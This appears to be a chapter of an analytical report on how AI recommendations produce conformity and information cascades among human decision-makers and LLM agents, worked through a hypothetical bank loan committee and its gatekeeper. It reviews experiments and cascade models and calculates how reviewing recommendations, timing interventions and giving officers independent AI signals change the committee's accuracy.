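Moral questions offer a different test, because it is harder to argue that an AI has better information about them. Venerina, Koch and colleagues (2026), in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity*, gave 165 people in Russia 18 dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save several. The researchers work in a laboratory at the bank Sberbank. A control group answered without outside influence. In a second group, each participant joined a video call with six other people, who were working for the researchers and gave identical answers. The other two groups heard recorded messages in a robotic voice, played by a researcher, and believed they came from an AI. One of these groups heard only the answers, and the other also heard a sentence or two of moral reasoning. On 12 of the dilemmas, the answer from the other people or the supposed AI went against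 the usual moral view.

The researchers measured conformity with an index on which a lower number means more conformity. The group that heard six people scored 1.12, the group that heard an AI with reasons scored 1.23, and the group that heard an AI without reasons scored 1.56. The difference between the first two could easily be due to chance, but with about 40 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a moderate difference. The comparison between the two AI groups is the cleanest because only the reasoning differed. The human majority had six voices and gave no reasons, while the AI had one voice, so we can't tell from this study how a person and an AI would compare on equal terms.

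Participants spoke their answers aloud and also wrote them on a private form. In the group that heard six people, the spoken and private answers differed in 56% of cases. In the AI groups, they differed in 2.6% of cases when the AI gave reasons and 0.8% when it didn't. Many people had agreed with the human majority aloud but disagreed in private. "What is AI going to do to me? A crowd might judge me," one participant said. Those who followed the AI's reasoning also wrote its answer on their private form.

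Venerina and colleagues suggest that an AI's reasoning may change people's attitudes in a lasting way, but their experiment did not test this, because people filled in the form during the same session. The reason officers conform still matters to the committee, because a sealed ballot helps only if they are going along with colleagues for fear of being judged. Officers persuaded by the AI's explanation will cast the same vote in secret, and will repeat the AI's reasoning to a reviewer who asks privately for their honest opinion.

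When AI systems make up enough of a group, they can also influence people who disagree with them. *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, September 2026) reports an experiment in which groups of 24 described the same abstract shape over 40 rounds. In each round, members were paired at random and each wrote a description. They then saw their partner's description and a score for how similar the two were. Some members were AI agents, programs built on a language model that took part as if they were people.

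When AI agents made up 12.5% of the group, the final descriptions were 8% more alike than in an all-human group, and the agents tended to adapt to the humans. Agreement fell by 23% when agents made up a third of the group and by 15% when they made up half. It recovered when they made up 75%, but then the humans were adapting to the agents. The humans had preferred to compare the shape to real things, such as a sitting rabbit, but the final wording in the group with 75% agents was mostly about triangles and squares.

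People were at first less willing to adopt a description if they thought an AI had written it. That reluctance faded in the group with 75% AI agents, even though its human members agreed less with the final description than people in the group with few agents. Chen and colleagues attribute this to conformity pressure, because people were more willing to adopt wording close to the rest of the group's. Only six humans took part in a group with that many agents, so this finding is tentative.

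The experiment was about shared wording, not factual error, since no description of an abstract shape is wrong and the participants' job was to match one another. An officer who adopts the AI's term for a type of risk may make the committee's discussions easier without making its decisions worse. But the results show that people can adopt an AI's language without being persuaded that it is better, so a reviewer can infer little from shared phrases in five officers' notes about whether the officers agree with the AI.

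### Several AIs that agree

A bank might show its officers recommendations from several AIs, hoping that differences between them will encourage independent thought. Tsuchiya and Baba tested such panels with 348 people on a Japanese crowdsourcing platform. Each participant judged 50 cases of one kind, predicting whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, or whether someone would want to see a speed-dating partner again. They gave a first answer, read the advice of one, three or five AIs with short explanations, and then gave a final answer. Every AI was right on 70% of cases, and the participants' first answers were right on 64%.

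Three AIs helped more than one on two of the three tasks. Accuracy rose from 70.6% with one AI to 73.7% with three on the income task, and from about 64% to 68% on the dating task. The reoffending task showed no clear difference. Five AIs did not improve accuracy further on any task.

Agreement within the panel affected people's behaviour much more. The table gives the share of cases in which participants who started with the opposite answer to the panel's majority switched to the majority's view.

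| Panel | Income | Reoffending | Dating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three AIs, all agree | 84% | 56% | 63% |
| Three AIs, one dissents | 44% | 28% | 35% |
| Five AIs, all agree | 88% | 67% | 65% |
| Five AIs, one dissents | 74% | 38% | 42% |
| Five AIs, two dissent | 30% | 21% | 28% |

One dissenting AI in a panel of three cut switching by almost half on every task. In a panel of five, it clearly reduced switching on the reoffending and dating tasks, but the smaller fall on the income task could have been due to chance.

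Some of this switching was sensible, because Tsuchiya and Baba did not randomise when the AIs agreed, and unanimous panels were more accurate. The cases where the participant's first answer was right and the panel's majority was wrong are therefore more informative. In those cases, people facing three unanimous AIs kept their correct answer only 21% of the time on the income task, 42% on the reoffending task and 32% on the dating task. When one AI dissented, they kept it 60%, 75% and 65% of the time.

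However, dissent led people to keep more of their own answers, including the wrong ones. When the majority was right and the participant had started out wrong, people accepted the correction less often if one of the three AIs disagreed. On the income task, acceptance fell from 90% to 46%. People also became more confident after seeing a unanimous panel and less confident after seeing a divided panel of three.

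Some participants' comments suggest they counted the AIs' answers as votes, while one felt they "had to go along" with the majority. But people reported little pressure overall, and those who felt more pressure changed their answers more often in only one of the nine combinations of task and panel size. In a second study, giving the AIs human faces, names and a conversational style made no measurable difference to accuracy or to how much people relied on them. This evidence suggests that people follow a panel mainly for the information its answers provide, rather than because of social pressure, though pressure may still influence some people.

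If people treat agreement between AIs as information, they may give it too much weight when the AIs make the same mistakes, as language models from different companies often do. The AIs in this experiment were simple statistical models trained on the same 500 cases.

### What one ally changes

Asch found a similar weakness in human majorities. When one other member of the group gave the correct answer aloud, participants went along with the majority only about a quarter as often. The ally showed them that someone else was prepared to disagree, but told them nothing new about the lines, which they could already see. Even a dissenter who gave a different wrong answer made participants more independent. When an ally who had been answering correctly began giving the majority's answers, participants' errors rose again.

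This suggests that a gatekeeper can both block bad recommendations and, by disagreeing openly, make it easier for an officer to vote as she already thinks. Open disagreement matters most for an officer who is privately sure that the loan is bad but keeps quiet because everyone else seems to favour it.

An ally can also supply evidence. Suppose again that the strong AI recommends approval and an officer thinks the file looks bad. The gatekeeper, who is as accurate as she is and has read the file independently, says it looks bad to him too. Her total is now 1.73 − 0.85 − 0.85 = 0.03, which is a 51% chance that the firm is sound, compared with 71% before he spoke. She no longer has much reason to prefer the AI's answer to her own. If the bank in fact runs the weak AI and she wrongly thinks it is strong, she will still arrive at 51%, but the true chance is only 22%. The gatekeeper's objection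 makes up for most of her over-trust even though nobody has corrected it.

A reviewer's objection can help an officer speak up only if the officers hear it before they vote. If he refuses to sign afterwards, he may stop the loan, but it is too late to support her. He must also have formed his own view. If he is repeating a doubt she mentioned to him earlier, she will mistake her own judgement for a second opinion.

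Asch's ally was a fellow participant with no authority, while a gatekeeper may be senior to the officers. They might then follow him as readily as they followed the AI, and they would all share his mistakes. None of these experiments tested a human reviewer who objects to an AI's recommendation in front of colleagues. The closest is the experiment by Zhong and colleagues, in which participants sometimes saw a human clinician contradict one or more AIs. Participants gave the clinician's opinion at least as much weight as that of an equally accurate AI, but the clinicians were imaginary and had no rank.

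### From crowd-workers to loan officers

All these experiments took place online or in a laboratory, and none involved employees doing their usual jobs. A crowd-worker who contradicts an AI works alone, leaves when the task is over, and does not have to explain herself to a manager. An officer who holds up a loan has colleagues who will remember it. The 56% gap between spoken and private answers in the video-call experiment shows how strongly people can respond even to an audience of strangers.

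Career concerns could make a loan officer more or less likely to follow an AI. She has a reputation to protect, which gives her a reason to conform that a crowd-worker lacks. But if the bank holds her personally responsible for bad loans whatever the AI recommended, she has a stronger reason to check its recommendations. A crowd-worker may suspect that the client who supplied the AI wants her to agree with it, and may follow it to make sure she gets paid.

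Expertise also complicates the comparison. The crowd-workers in the image studies were already perfect at their task, and those who played physicians had no medical knowledge. A loan officer falls between the two. She knows things about local firms that the AI may not, so she has more to lose by following it, but she may also be more willing to trust herself. Zhong and colleagues note that experts tend to hesitate before using AI advice, so an organisation of experts might suffer more from ignored recommendations than from conformity, at least at first. Unlike participants in a single session, employees also see the AI succeed and fail over months of work, though a lender may wait a year or more to learn that a recommendation was wrong.

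These participants were also not reviewing an AI's output for someone else, as a gatekeeper does. Experiments on people in that role have their own problems.

The experiments show that people sometimes abandon a correct judgement for an AI's wrong one, and that unanimity and persuasive reasons make this more likely. They don't show how often the bank's own officers do it. In the committee example, that rate is r, the probability that an officer follows the AI instead of judging alone. In the study by Tsuchiya and Baba, people who saw a single AI switched to its answer in 33% to 54% of disagreements, depending on the task, somewhat below the 0.6 invented for the example. A bank could measure its own r by asking officers to record a decision before they see the recommendation, then counting how often they change it when the AI disagrees.

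## How one recommendation becomes a cascade

When the committee's officers vote in turn, each vote is evidence for everyone who votes later. If an officer follows the AI, later voters can't see whether she based her vote on the file or on the AI's recommendation. In a sealed ballot, her choice to follow the AI would affect only her own vote.

Lu and colleagues worked out the consequences by adding one AI signal to the classic cascade model. They were modelling social media, where a platform labels a news story as probably real or fake and users post their own verdicts one after another, but the structure is the same as the committee's. Each person has a private judgement that is right with probability q. Everyone sees the same AI recommendation, which is right with probability α. They also see the earlier decisions, but not the reasons for them. The people in the model know both accuracies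 and weigh the evidence correctly, so none of their mistakes come from over-trust.

### What the first vote reveals

A running total, in log-odds, tracks the evidence that everyone can see. The total starts at zero without an AI, and at 1.73 if the strong AI recommends approval. The recommendation counts only once, however many officers read it, because they all read the same one. After that, a vote changes the total only if it reveals how the voter read the file.

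If the first officer thinks the file looks good, her own total is 1.73 + 0.85 = 2.58, and she approves. If she thinks it looks bad, her total is 1.73 − 0.85 = 0.88, and she still approves. The second officer can work this out, so he learns nothing from her vote. The public total stays at 1.73, and he and the other three officers also approve the file regardless of what they think of it. The minutes record five approvals, none of which depended on what the officers read.

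This happens whenever α is at least q, a condition Lu and colleagues call the Gateway, because a single contrary reading then can't outweigh the AI. (If α equals q, a contrary reading cancels the recommendation, and they assume that the person goes along with the AI.) In the classic cascade, the first two officers reveal their readings before the others stop adding evidence, but when the Gateway condition holds, even the first officer adds none. The committee therefore follows every recommendation, right or wrong, and is correct exactly as often as the AI, 85% of the time.

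With the weak AI, the first officer's vote still depends on her own reading. If the AI recommends approval, the public total starts at 0.41. An officer who reads the file as good reaches 1.26 and approves. One who reads it as bad reaches −0.44 and declines, so her vote reveals her reading. If she approves, the public total becomes 1.26, which no single reading can overturn, and a cascade of approvals begins. If she declines, the public total becomes −0.44, and the second officer's vote also depends on his reading. If he reads the file as good, he approves and the total returns to 0.41. If he reads it as bad, he declines, the total falls to −1.29, and a cascade of rejections begins.

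From the starting point, a single reading that agrees with the AI is therefore enough to start a cascade in its favour, while a cascade against it takes two contrary readings in a row. Let p be the probability that an officer's reading agrees with the AI, and u the probability that the queue ends up following it. Either the first officer agrees, or the first disagrees and the second agrees, which returns the queue to its starting point:

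u = p + (1 − p) × p × u, so u = p / (1 − p + p²).

When the AI is right, p is 0.7, and a long queue keeps the correct recommendation 88.6% of the time. When the AI is wrong, p is 0.3, and the queue corrects the recommendation 62.0% of the time and follows it the other 38.0%. A committee of five deciding by majority vote does almost the same, keeping a correct recommendation 87.8% of the time and correcting a wrong one 62.4% of the time.

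### Why a more accurate AI can do worse

The weak AI's accuracy doesn't appear in that formula. An AI that is right 51% of the time and one that is right 69% of the time have the same influence on the queue, because in both cases one reading that agrees with the AI starts a cascade. The better AI makes fewer mistakes, but the officers are no better at catching them.

At the Gateway, a small increase in the AI's accuracy can make the queue much less accurate. When the AI is right 69% of the time, the queue is right 80.4% of the time. When the AI is right 71% of the time, the officers' readings stop affecting their votes, and the queue is right only 71% of the time. Lu and colleagues calculate that, when private judgements are right 70% of the time, letting the AI lead is worthwhile only if it is right more than 84.5% of the time. The committee's strong AI is just above that threshold. If spreading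 a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as discarding a correct one, their formula raises the threshold to 94%.

Even a weak AI that everyone trusts to the right degree can harm the queue, because it lets a cascade start after one reading instead of two. The queue is right 78.0% of the time with the weak AI. It is right 84.5% of the time without any AI, under the committee's rule that an undecided officer follows her own reading. In the version by Lu and colleagues, an undecided officer follows the public evidence instead. Without an AI, everyone then copies the first person and the queue is right only 70% of the time, so the same weak AI looks like an improvement.

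The model also assumes that sound and unsound firms are equally common. Lu and colleagues relax this assumption in an appendix, and their result matters to banks, most of which presumably see more good applicants than bad ones. Suppose 62% of applicants would repay. Officers then lean towards approval before they see any evidence, and a recommendation to approve starts an immediate cascade if the AI is right at least 58.6% of the time. A recommendation to decline does so only if the AI is right at least 79.4% of the time. Under those conditions, even the weak AI could get a bad loan approved without any officer's reading affecting the vote.

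Two other changes to the model make immediate cascades less common. The first is to have the AI give a score instead of a yes or no. A cascade then starts with the first officer only when the score is extreme enough to outweigh one reading. The second is to let some private judgements be much stronger than others. The officer who noticed the double-counted invoices will then vote against the strong AI, and her colleagues will learn a great deal from her vote, because only unusually good evidence could have produced it.

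### What the reviewer learns from five approvals

A reviewer who treats each approval as independent evidence is again 98.6% confident after five approvals, and each further approval multiplies the odds by 2.33. After 20 approvals, the reviewer would put the odds at more than 20 million to one. But if all the approvers followed the strong AI, the evidence still supports only 85% confidence, the same as before anyone voted.

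Lu and colleagues prove that this error grows in proportion to the number of votes. It grows at the same rate whether the AI is strong, weak or absent, because someone who counts votes makes the same mistake in all three cases. The AI does change how much evidence is behind the agreement. In a classic cascade, the agreement is based on two officers' readings of the file. When the strong AI leads the cascade, the agreement isn't based on any officer's reading, even though five officers have read the file.

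The reviewer in the example may make a worse mistake than just counting the votes, because he also sees the recommendation. If he adds the two, he gets 1.73 + 4.24 = 5.97, or 99.7% confidence. He then expects about one mistake in every 400 unanimous files, when he should expect 60.

Introducing the AI partway through the voting creates a different problem for anyone reading the minutes, because the votes may reflect two cascades. In simulations by Lu and colleagues, a strong AI redirects everyone who votes after it appears, even if a cascade has already formed. But the majority agrees with the AI only if it appears early enough to influence more than half of the votes. If the officers see the recommendation just before the fourth vote, the first three votes may reflect one cascade and the last two another.

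### How people weighed the AI in an experiment

Real people don't know their own accuracy or the AI's, so Lu and colleagues compared their model with data from an experiment that Lu and others had published in 2022. The experiment had 480 sequences, in each of which 11 people judged, one after another, whether a news story was real or fake. People had no AI in 160 sequences, saw the AI's verdict before forming their own impression in another 160, and saw it afterwards in the remaining 160. The AI judged 75% of the stories correctly. People's own impressions were right about 51.5% of the time, barely better than guessing.

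Lu and colleagues reject the strict version of their model as a description of behaviour. It predicts that people who knew those figures would follow the AI every time, so each group would be unanimous. In fact, the first person in the sequence agreed with the AI about 65% of the time. All 11 agreed with it in 4% of the sequences in which the AI came first and in 12% of those in which it came later.

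The AI still had considerable influence. When it was wrong, the majority reached the right verdict in only 33% to 38% of sequences, compared with about 54% without the AI.

Lu and colleagues then estimated that the average person gave the AI about half as much weight as their own impression (0.49, 95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.67). This estimate uses only the sequences in which people recorded an impression before seeing the AI's recommendation, because seeing it first could have influenced their impression. Given how poor their impressions were, people should have given the AI about 18 times as much weight as an impression.

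By this measure, the average person was below the Gateway and would not have followed the AI alone against their own impression. But each earlier vote that agreed with the AI added about 0.15 times the weight of a person's own impression. The AI and four such votes add up to 0.49 + 4 × 0.15 = 1.09, enough to outweigh a contrary impression. In a committee of five people like this, only the last to vote would go against her own impression, and only if the other four had all agreed with the AI.

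People varied widely around this average. About 20% of participants were in a group that gave the AI at least as much weight as their own impression, and about 1.8 times as much on average. Another 46% gave it much less, and the statistical method could not clearly place the remaining 34%. In the sequences without an AI, no comparable group gave a single earlier vote that much weight. The AI also seemed to carry more weight when people saw its recommendation before forming their own impression (equal to about 6.1 earlier votes) than when they saw it afterwards (about 3.5).

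These data are about news on a simulated social media platform, so applying them to an organisation is an inference. Loan officers know far more about lending than the participants knew about the stories, and they answer to an employer. The data also conflict with the model's assumption that people's private judgements are independent. Agreement with the AI ranged from 12% to 100% depending on the story, and about a third of the groups went against the AI whether it was right or wrong. Some stories evidently gave many people the same impression, as some loan files would.

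### What happens when people misjudge the AI

The Gateway depends on how accurate people believe the AI is. Lu and colleagues simulated queues of 50 people who were each right 70% of the time but could misjudge the AI's accuracy. Whenever people believed the AI was right at least 70% of the time, the whole queue followed it, whatever its true accuracy.

When the AI was actually right 55% of the time, over-trust cut the share of correct outcomes from about 77% to 55%. If people treat the AI as weak, they keep 88.6% of its correct recommendations and fix 62.0% of its wrong ones, so the share of correct outcomes is 0.55 × 0.886 + 0.45 × 0.620 ≈ 0.77. If they think it is strong, they follow it every time and are right only 55% of the time, which is less often than they would be without it.

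The same calculation for the bank's two AIs shows how different the two kinds of misjudgement can be.

| AI's true accuracy | Accuracy officers believe | Correct advice kept | Wrong advice corrected | Queue right overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 70% or more | 100% | 0% | 85.0% |
| 85% | Between 50% and 70% | 88.6% | 62.0% | 84.6% |
| 60% | Between 50% and 70% | 88.6% | 62.0% | 78.0% |
| 60% | 70% or more | 100% | 0% | 60.0% |

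Over-trusting the weak AI lowers the bank's accuracy by 18 percentage points, while under-trusting the strong one lowers it by less than half a point. The loss from under-trust grows as the AI improves. A queue whose members treat an AI as weak evidence can be right at most 88.6% of the time, so it would waste much of the value of an AI that was right 95% of the time.

In this model, a small error in officers' beliefs about the AI's accuracy has either no effect or a very large one. Officers who think the weak AI is right 69% of the time do as well as officers who know its true accuracy, but those who think it is right 71% of the time follow it every time. In practice the change would be more gradual, because people differ in how much they trust an AI and don't apply their beliefs consistently.

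People compare the AI with themselves, so they can also follow it because they underrate their own judgement. A new officer who knows that the AI is right only 60% of the time may still defer to it if she believes she is right only 55% of the time. In further simulations, Lu and colleagues found that giving people independent AI signals limited the damage from over-trust more reliably than calling in an expert when a cascade was slow to form.

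### When nobody knows who used the AI

In the model by Lu and colleagues, everyone knows that everyone else has seen the recommendation. In many offices, though, some people consult an AI and others don't, and their colleagues can't tell who did. *AI in Information Cascades* (Wang, 2026) is a theoretical study of what people can learn from one another's decisions in that situation. Its results are more provisional than those of a finished paper, because Wang presented them in slides, dated May 2026, without full proofs.

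Each person in Wang's model is either an AI user, who sees only the AI's signal, or an independent, who sees only their own private signal. Everyone knows how common AI users are and how accurate both kinds of signal are, but not whether an earlier decision came from an AI user or an independent. Shared use of the AI makes a run of identical decisions more likely, an effect Wang calls echo-herding. But it also gives people a reason to discount such a run, because several of the decisions may repeat one signal, and Wang calls this effect the echo-discount.

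When two officers may both rely on the same AI, they agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence. Suppose that half the officers use the AI and, for simplicity, that it is right 70% of the time, the same as an officer. The chance that the first two officers both used it is one in four. Overall, the two officers agree on 69% of files, compared with 58% if both had read the file themselves. A sound firm gets two approvals with probability 0.25 × 0.7 + 0.75 × 0.49 = 0.54, and an unsound firm with probability 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.14. Two approvals therefore imply a 79% chance that the firm is sound, compared with 84.5% if both officers had certainly read the file. In this example, the reduction is too small to prevent a cascade, because an independent third officer who reads the file as bad would still put the chance at 62% and approve.

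Which effect is stronger depends partly on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is less accurate than the independents, the AI users stop relying on it almost at once. Suppose the AI is right 60% of the time and the independents 70%. The AI recommends declining, but the first officer approves. The second officer, an AI user, has seen the recommendation, so she knows that the first officer must have read the file himself and liked it. His reading is more reliable than her AI, so she approves too. Her vote adds no information, but the third officer can't tell that she copied the first.

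Wang finds that when more than half of people use a weak AI like this, a wrong cascade is more likely than without AI. When few people use it, the result depends on what undecided people do. If they follow their own signal, any use of the AI makes a wrong cascade more likely. If they toss a coin, a small amount of AI use makes a wrong cascade less likely, because the discount delays the cascade and more independents act on their own signals.

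When the AI is more accurate, by contrast, every independent follows the first vote, because it may have come from the AI and is therefore stronger evidence than an independent's own reading. AI users know more, so if the AI contradicts the first vote, the first AI user to arrive votes against everyone before her, perhaps after a long series of identical decisions. The others can then infer from her dissent what the AI recommended.

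What happens next depends on whether the AI's recommendation is stronger evidence than two independent readings that agree. If independent officers are right 70% of the time, the AI must be more than 84.5% accurate to meet that test. Above that level, later officers follow the recommendation once it is revealed, so the chance of a wrong cascade equals the AI's error rate, which is 15% for the bank's strong AI. The share of officers who use the AI affects only how soon the recommendation is revealed, though in a small committee it may never be revealed. If one officer in ten uses the AI, there is a 59% chance that no one on a committee of five does.

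When the AI's accuracy is below 84.5%, independents can still act on their own readings after they learn what it recommended, so they can still correct it. A small improvement that takes the AI past this threshold can therefore make a wrong cascade more likely. In Wang's example, where 10% of people use the AI, the chance of a wrong cascade jumps by about 4 percentage points at the threshold, and the AI has to become about 4 points more accurate to offset the jump. The chance also jumps by about 3 points at a lower accuracy. Lu and colleagues place the main drop in group performance at 70%, because everyone in their model sees the AI's recommendation from the start. In both models, the group does worse once the AI is accurate enough that people who could have corrected it stop acting on their own readings.

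It is also harder in an office than in Wang's model to know how much to discount a run of agreement, because people seldom know how many of their colleagues use an AI or how good it is. In *Sequential Learning under Informational Ambiguity*, Chen (2026) studies this kind of uncertainty in a model without AI and proves that cascades are almost certain to form if people are unsure enough about how others got their information and judge each choice by its worst case. This suggests, though neither model tests it, that hidden AI use could lead to cascades even among people who suspect their colleagues' agreement is less independent than it looks.

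### Cascades among AI agents

A cascade can also form before a case reaches a human gatekeeper. This can happen when an organisation passes the case through several AI agents and each agent has access to the earlier agents' choices.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues) tested this in October 2026 by adapting Music Lab, an experiment with people that Salganik, Dodds and Watts published in 2006. Participants chose among 48 unfamiliar songs, and only some could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each one. Those who could were divided into eight separate groups, or "worlds", so the researchers could check whether the same songs became popular in each.

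Hashemi and colleagues used 48 new songs and 13 language models. For each model, they created one world of 1,440 agents who chose independently and 16 worlds of 720 agents who saw how many recommendations each song had already received. In eight of those 16 worlds, the songs appeared in random order, and in the other eight, the most recommended came first. Each agent had an invented age, country and taste in music. It picked four titles from the list, read the lyrics, and decided whether to recommend each song.

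Every model's recommendations moved away from its independent choices once the agents could see the counts. On the researchers' measure of divergence, the average shift was about nine times as large as among the people in Music Lab when the songs were in random order, and about four times as large when the most popular came first. The outcome also became hard to predict. Different songs succeeded in different worlds, although the model and the songs were the same, whereas two random halves of a population without counts produced almost the same ranking. For all 13 models, when the most popular songs came first, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later success better than its appeal in the independent world did.

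Human cascades tended to correct themselves. In 15 of the 16 human worlds with visible counts, choices moved closer to people's independent preferences in the second half of the experiment. The language models showed no such consistent trend, though Hashemi and colleagues point out that correction might have come in a longer run.

Models that scored higher on a general test of ability herded less, and so did reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. When the most popular songs appeared first, GPT-5's choices shifted about as far from those it made independently as people's did, while those of Gemma 3 4B, a small model, shifted more than eight times as far. Newer systems may therefore herd less than most of these 13 models did, but the more capable models did not reliably correct their cascades.

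The comparison with people is rough, because the human participants listened to songs, chose how many to try, and downloaded the ones they liked, while the agents read lyrics and made recommendations. No choice of song is right or wrong, so the experiment shows how far a group departs from its independent choices, not how often it makes mistakes. Part of the effect also came from the limit on how many songs each agent could read. An agent could recommend only songs it had picked to read, and it saw the counts before it picked. Agents herded less when they could read 12 songs instead of four. The closest equivalent at a bank would be a set of agents that choose which applications get a full review, since an application that none of them opens cannot be approved.

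A different task gave nearly the opposite result. In *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, a Federal Reserve staff working paper, Hansen and Lee (2025) used four language models to repeat a trading experiment first run with 32 finance professionals. Each trader received a private signal about an asset's value and could see earlier trades. The professionals ignored their own signals and followed a cascade in about 20% of decisions, while the models did so in 0% to 9%, depending on the version of the experiment. When the models did ignore their signals, they traded against the market trend instead of with it. Hansen and Lee found that the models relied too much on their own signals and missed profits they could have made by learning from other traders.

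Hansen and Lee used older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3, so the models' age and ability can't easily explain why their agents didn't follow the crowd. A difference in the tasks may explain it better, because each trading agent had a private signal before it acted, while the music agents had only a list of titles and the counts when they picked which songs to read. If so, agents that must read a loan file before they see one another's conclusions should herd less than agents that start from a list of earlier approvals. Neither experiment tested this directly.

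A bank that tests its agents one at a time could miss the problem. In the music experiment, each model gave consistent results when its agents worked alone, and unpredictable results only when the agents could see one another's choices. To find out whether its agents form cascades, the bank would have to run the same applications through the whole chain several times and check whether the decisions change.

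## What a gatekeeper can change

A gatekeeper can review the AI's recommendation before the committee sees it, intervene between officers' votes, or check the finished decision. The timing determines how much the officers have left to decide.

Two rates describe how well the gatekeeper reviews recommendations. The catch rate is the share of wrong recommendations that he blocks or corrects. The false-rejection rate is the share of correct recommendations that he blocks or changes for the worse. A gatekeeper who blocked everything would have a catch rate of 100%, so neither rate means much without the other. The bank's figures below are calculated for the invented committee and don't come from a study.

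### Before the committee sees the recommendation

Suppose the strong AI's recommendations go first to a careful gatekeeper, who catches 60% of the wrong ones but also blocks 10% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, 150 are wrong and 850 are correct. The gatekeeper passes 60 of the wrong ones and 765 of the correct ones, so the officers see 825 recommendations, of which 92.7% are correct. If they follow everything they see, the chance that a recommendation leads to a shared error falls from 15% to 6%.

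A hasty gatekeeper catches 10% of the wrong recommendations and blocks 2% of the correct ones. Out of 1,000 recommendations, he passes 135 wrong ones and 833 correct ones. The chance of a shared error is 13.5%, and a recommendation he has approved is right 86.1% of the time, barely more often than an unchecked one.

The bank's overall accuracy also depends on what happens to the blocked files. The careful gatekeeper blocks 90 wrong recommendations and 85 correct ones, so a blocked recommendation is about as likely to be right as wrong. If he replaces each one with its opposite, he corrects 90 errors and introduces 85. The hasty gatekeeper would correct 15 and introduce 17, leaving the bank slightly less accurate than with no gatekeeper. Both do better if they withhold the recommendation and let the five officers decide by sealed ballot, because a majority of officers working without the AI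 is right 83.7% of the time.

| Gatekeeper | Approved recommendations that are right | Wrong recommendations passed, as a share of all files | Bank right if he reverses what he blocks | Bank right if officers decide what he blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.0% | 15.0% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Careful | 92.7% | 6.0% | 85.5% | 91.1% |
| Hasty | 86.1% | 13.5% | 84.8% | 86.0% |

The last column is probably too optimistic. It assumes that the officers judge a blocked file as accurately as any other, but if a sound firm's accounts mislead the gatekeeper, they may mislead the officers too. Reviewers can also introduce errors. *Cascade! Human in the loop shortcomings can increase the risk of failures* (Kennedy, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) argues this about people who check the data behind recommender systems, but this short position paper doesn't measure how often it happens.

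However good the gatekeeper is, the officers all receive the same recommendation, and his approval gives them more reason to follow it. The careful gatekeeper passes 90% of correct recommendations and 40% of wrong ones, so his approval multiplies the odds that a recommendation is right by 0.9/0.4 = 2.25. This adds 0.81 to the log-odds, almost as much as one officer's favourable reading.

With the weak AI, that extra weight can make the committee less accurate. Officers who know that the AI is right only 60% of the time should trust their own readings, and their majority is then right 83.7% of the time. The recommendations that the careful gatekeeper passes are right 77.1% of the time, so an officer who is right 70% of the time should follow them. If all five do so, and rely on their own readings only when he blocks a recommendation, the committee is right 79.1% of the time. Each officer is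 more accurate than before, but the committee is less accurate because the officers' separate readings no longer affect most decisions.

### Mistaking a hasty gatekeeper for a careful one

Officers may know that someone checks the AI without knowing how well he does it. Suppose they believe the bank employs the careful gatekeeper when it actually employs the hasty one. With the strong AI, they expect 7.3% of approved recommendations to be wrong, but 13.9% are.

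That error changes what a well-informed officer does. Suppose the recommendation is to approve, but an officer has studied the accounts and is 90% sure that the firm is unsound. If she assumes that a careful gatekeeper passed the recommendation, the combined evidence gives a 59% chance that the firm is sound, so she approves. If the gatekeeper was in fact hasty, the chance is only 41%, and she should have trusted her objection and declined.

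The harm is much greater with the weak AI. The recommendations that the hasty gatekeeper approves are right 62.0% of the time, but the officers follow them because they think the figure is 77.1%. The committee's accuracy falls to 63.2%, about 20 percentage points below what the same five people would achieve without an AI or a gatekeeper.

### Between one officer and the next

A gatekeeper who steps in during the voting can influence only the votes still to come. Suppose the officers vote in turn, and the first two follow the strong AI and approve. The careful gatekeeper then announces that he would have blocked the recommendation. His objection almost exactly cancels the AI's evidence, so the third officer votes on her own reading.

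If the firm is unsound, she declines in 70% of cases. Her vote then leads the last two officers to decline as well, and the loan fails by three votes to two. In the other 30% of cases, she casts the third approval and the loan passes. If the gatekeeper had spoken before the first vote, the committee would have declined in 87.8% of such cases. After the third vote, he is too late unless the committee votes again.

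His mistaken objections also do less harm when he raises them late. Across all files, the committee is right 89.7% of the time if he speaks before the first vote and 88.8% if he speaks after the second.

A gatekeeper can also see how readily the officers agree as they vote. Lu and colleagues simulated a review that uses this clue, in which an expert steps in when a cascade is slow to form. They assumed the expert is always right, so the simulations test when to call for a review, not how well real people carry one out.

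Agreement should take longer when the AI is wrong, because more people's private judgements contradict a wrong recommendation than a correct one. This holds only while people still act on their own judgement. Even then, if they are right 70% of the time, agreement takes only about half a vote longer on average.

With the weak AI, a first vote against the recommendation raises the chance that the recommendation is wrong from 40% to 61%. If the second officer then sides with the AI, the chance returns to 40%, even though the committee has taken longer to agree. So in this model, the direction of the latest vote is a better warning of a wrong recommendation than the delay is.

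When people in the simulations gave the AI little enough weight to keep using their own judgement, expert review preserved nearly all of its correct recommendations and corrected about 70% of the wrong ones. Without review, people using the weak AI kept 88.6% of its correct recommendations and corrected 62.0% of the wrong ones. The expert would get the same results by stepping in whenever the first reader disagreed with the AI, because 70% of first readers would disagree with a wrong recommendation. Under this rule, the bank's expert would have to review 46% of the weak AI's files, so he would need plenty of time as well as perfect judgement.

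Slow agreement triggers this kind of review, so nobody calls the expert if everyone over-trusts the AI and follows it from the first vote. Lu and colleagues also simulated a mixed group, in which 60% of people gave the AI 0.4 times the weight it deserved and 40% gave it 2.5 times the weight it deserved. With the strong AI, agreement was slow enough to trigger a review in only 13% of sequences. The group corrected only 31% of the AI's wrong recommendations with expert review, up from 19% without it.

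### Giving officers different recommendations

A gatekeeper who controls what the officers see could also give them recommendations from different AIs. Lu and colleagues simulated this with queues of 60 people, each of whom received an AI signal whose errors were independent of the others'. Using independent signals worked more reliably than expert review, whether the AI was strong or weak and whether people trusted it too much or too little.

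Separate signals raised the share of correct outcomes in the mixed group from 85% to 99% with the strong AI, and from 77% to 88% with the weak AI. When everyone over-trusted the strong AI, the group corrected about 97% of the AI's errors with separate signals, compared with none with a shared signal.

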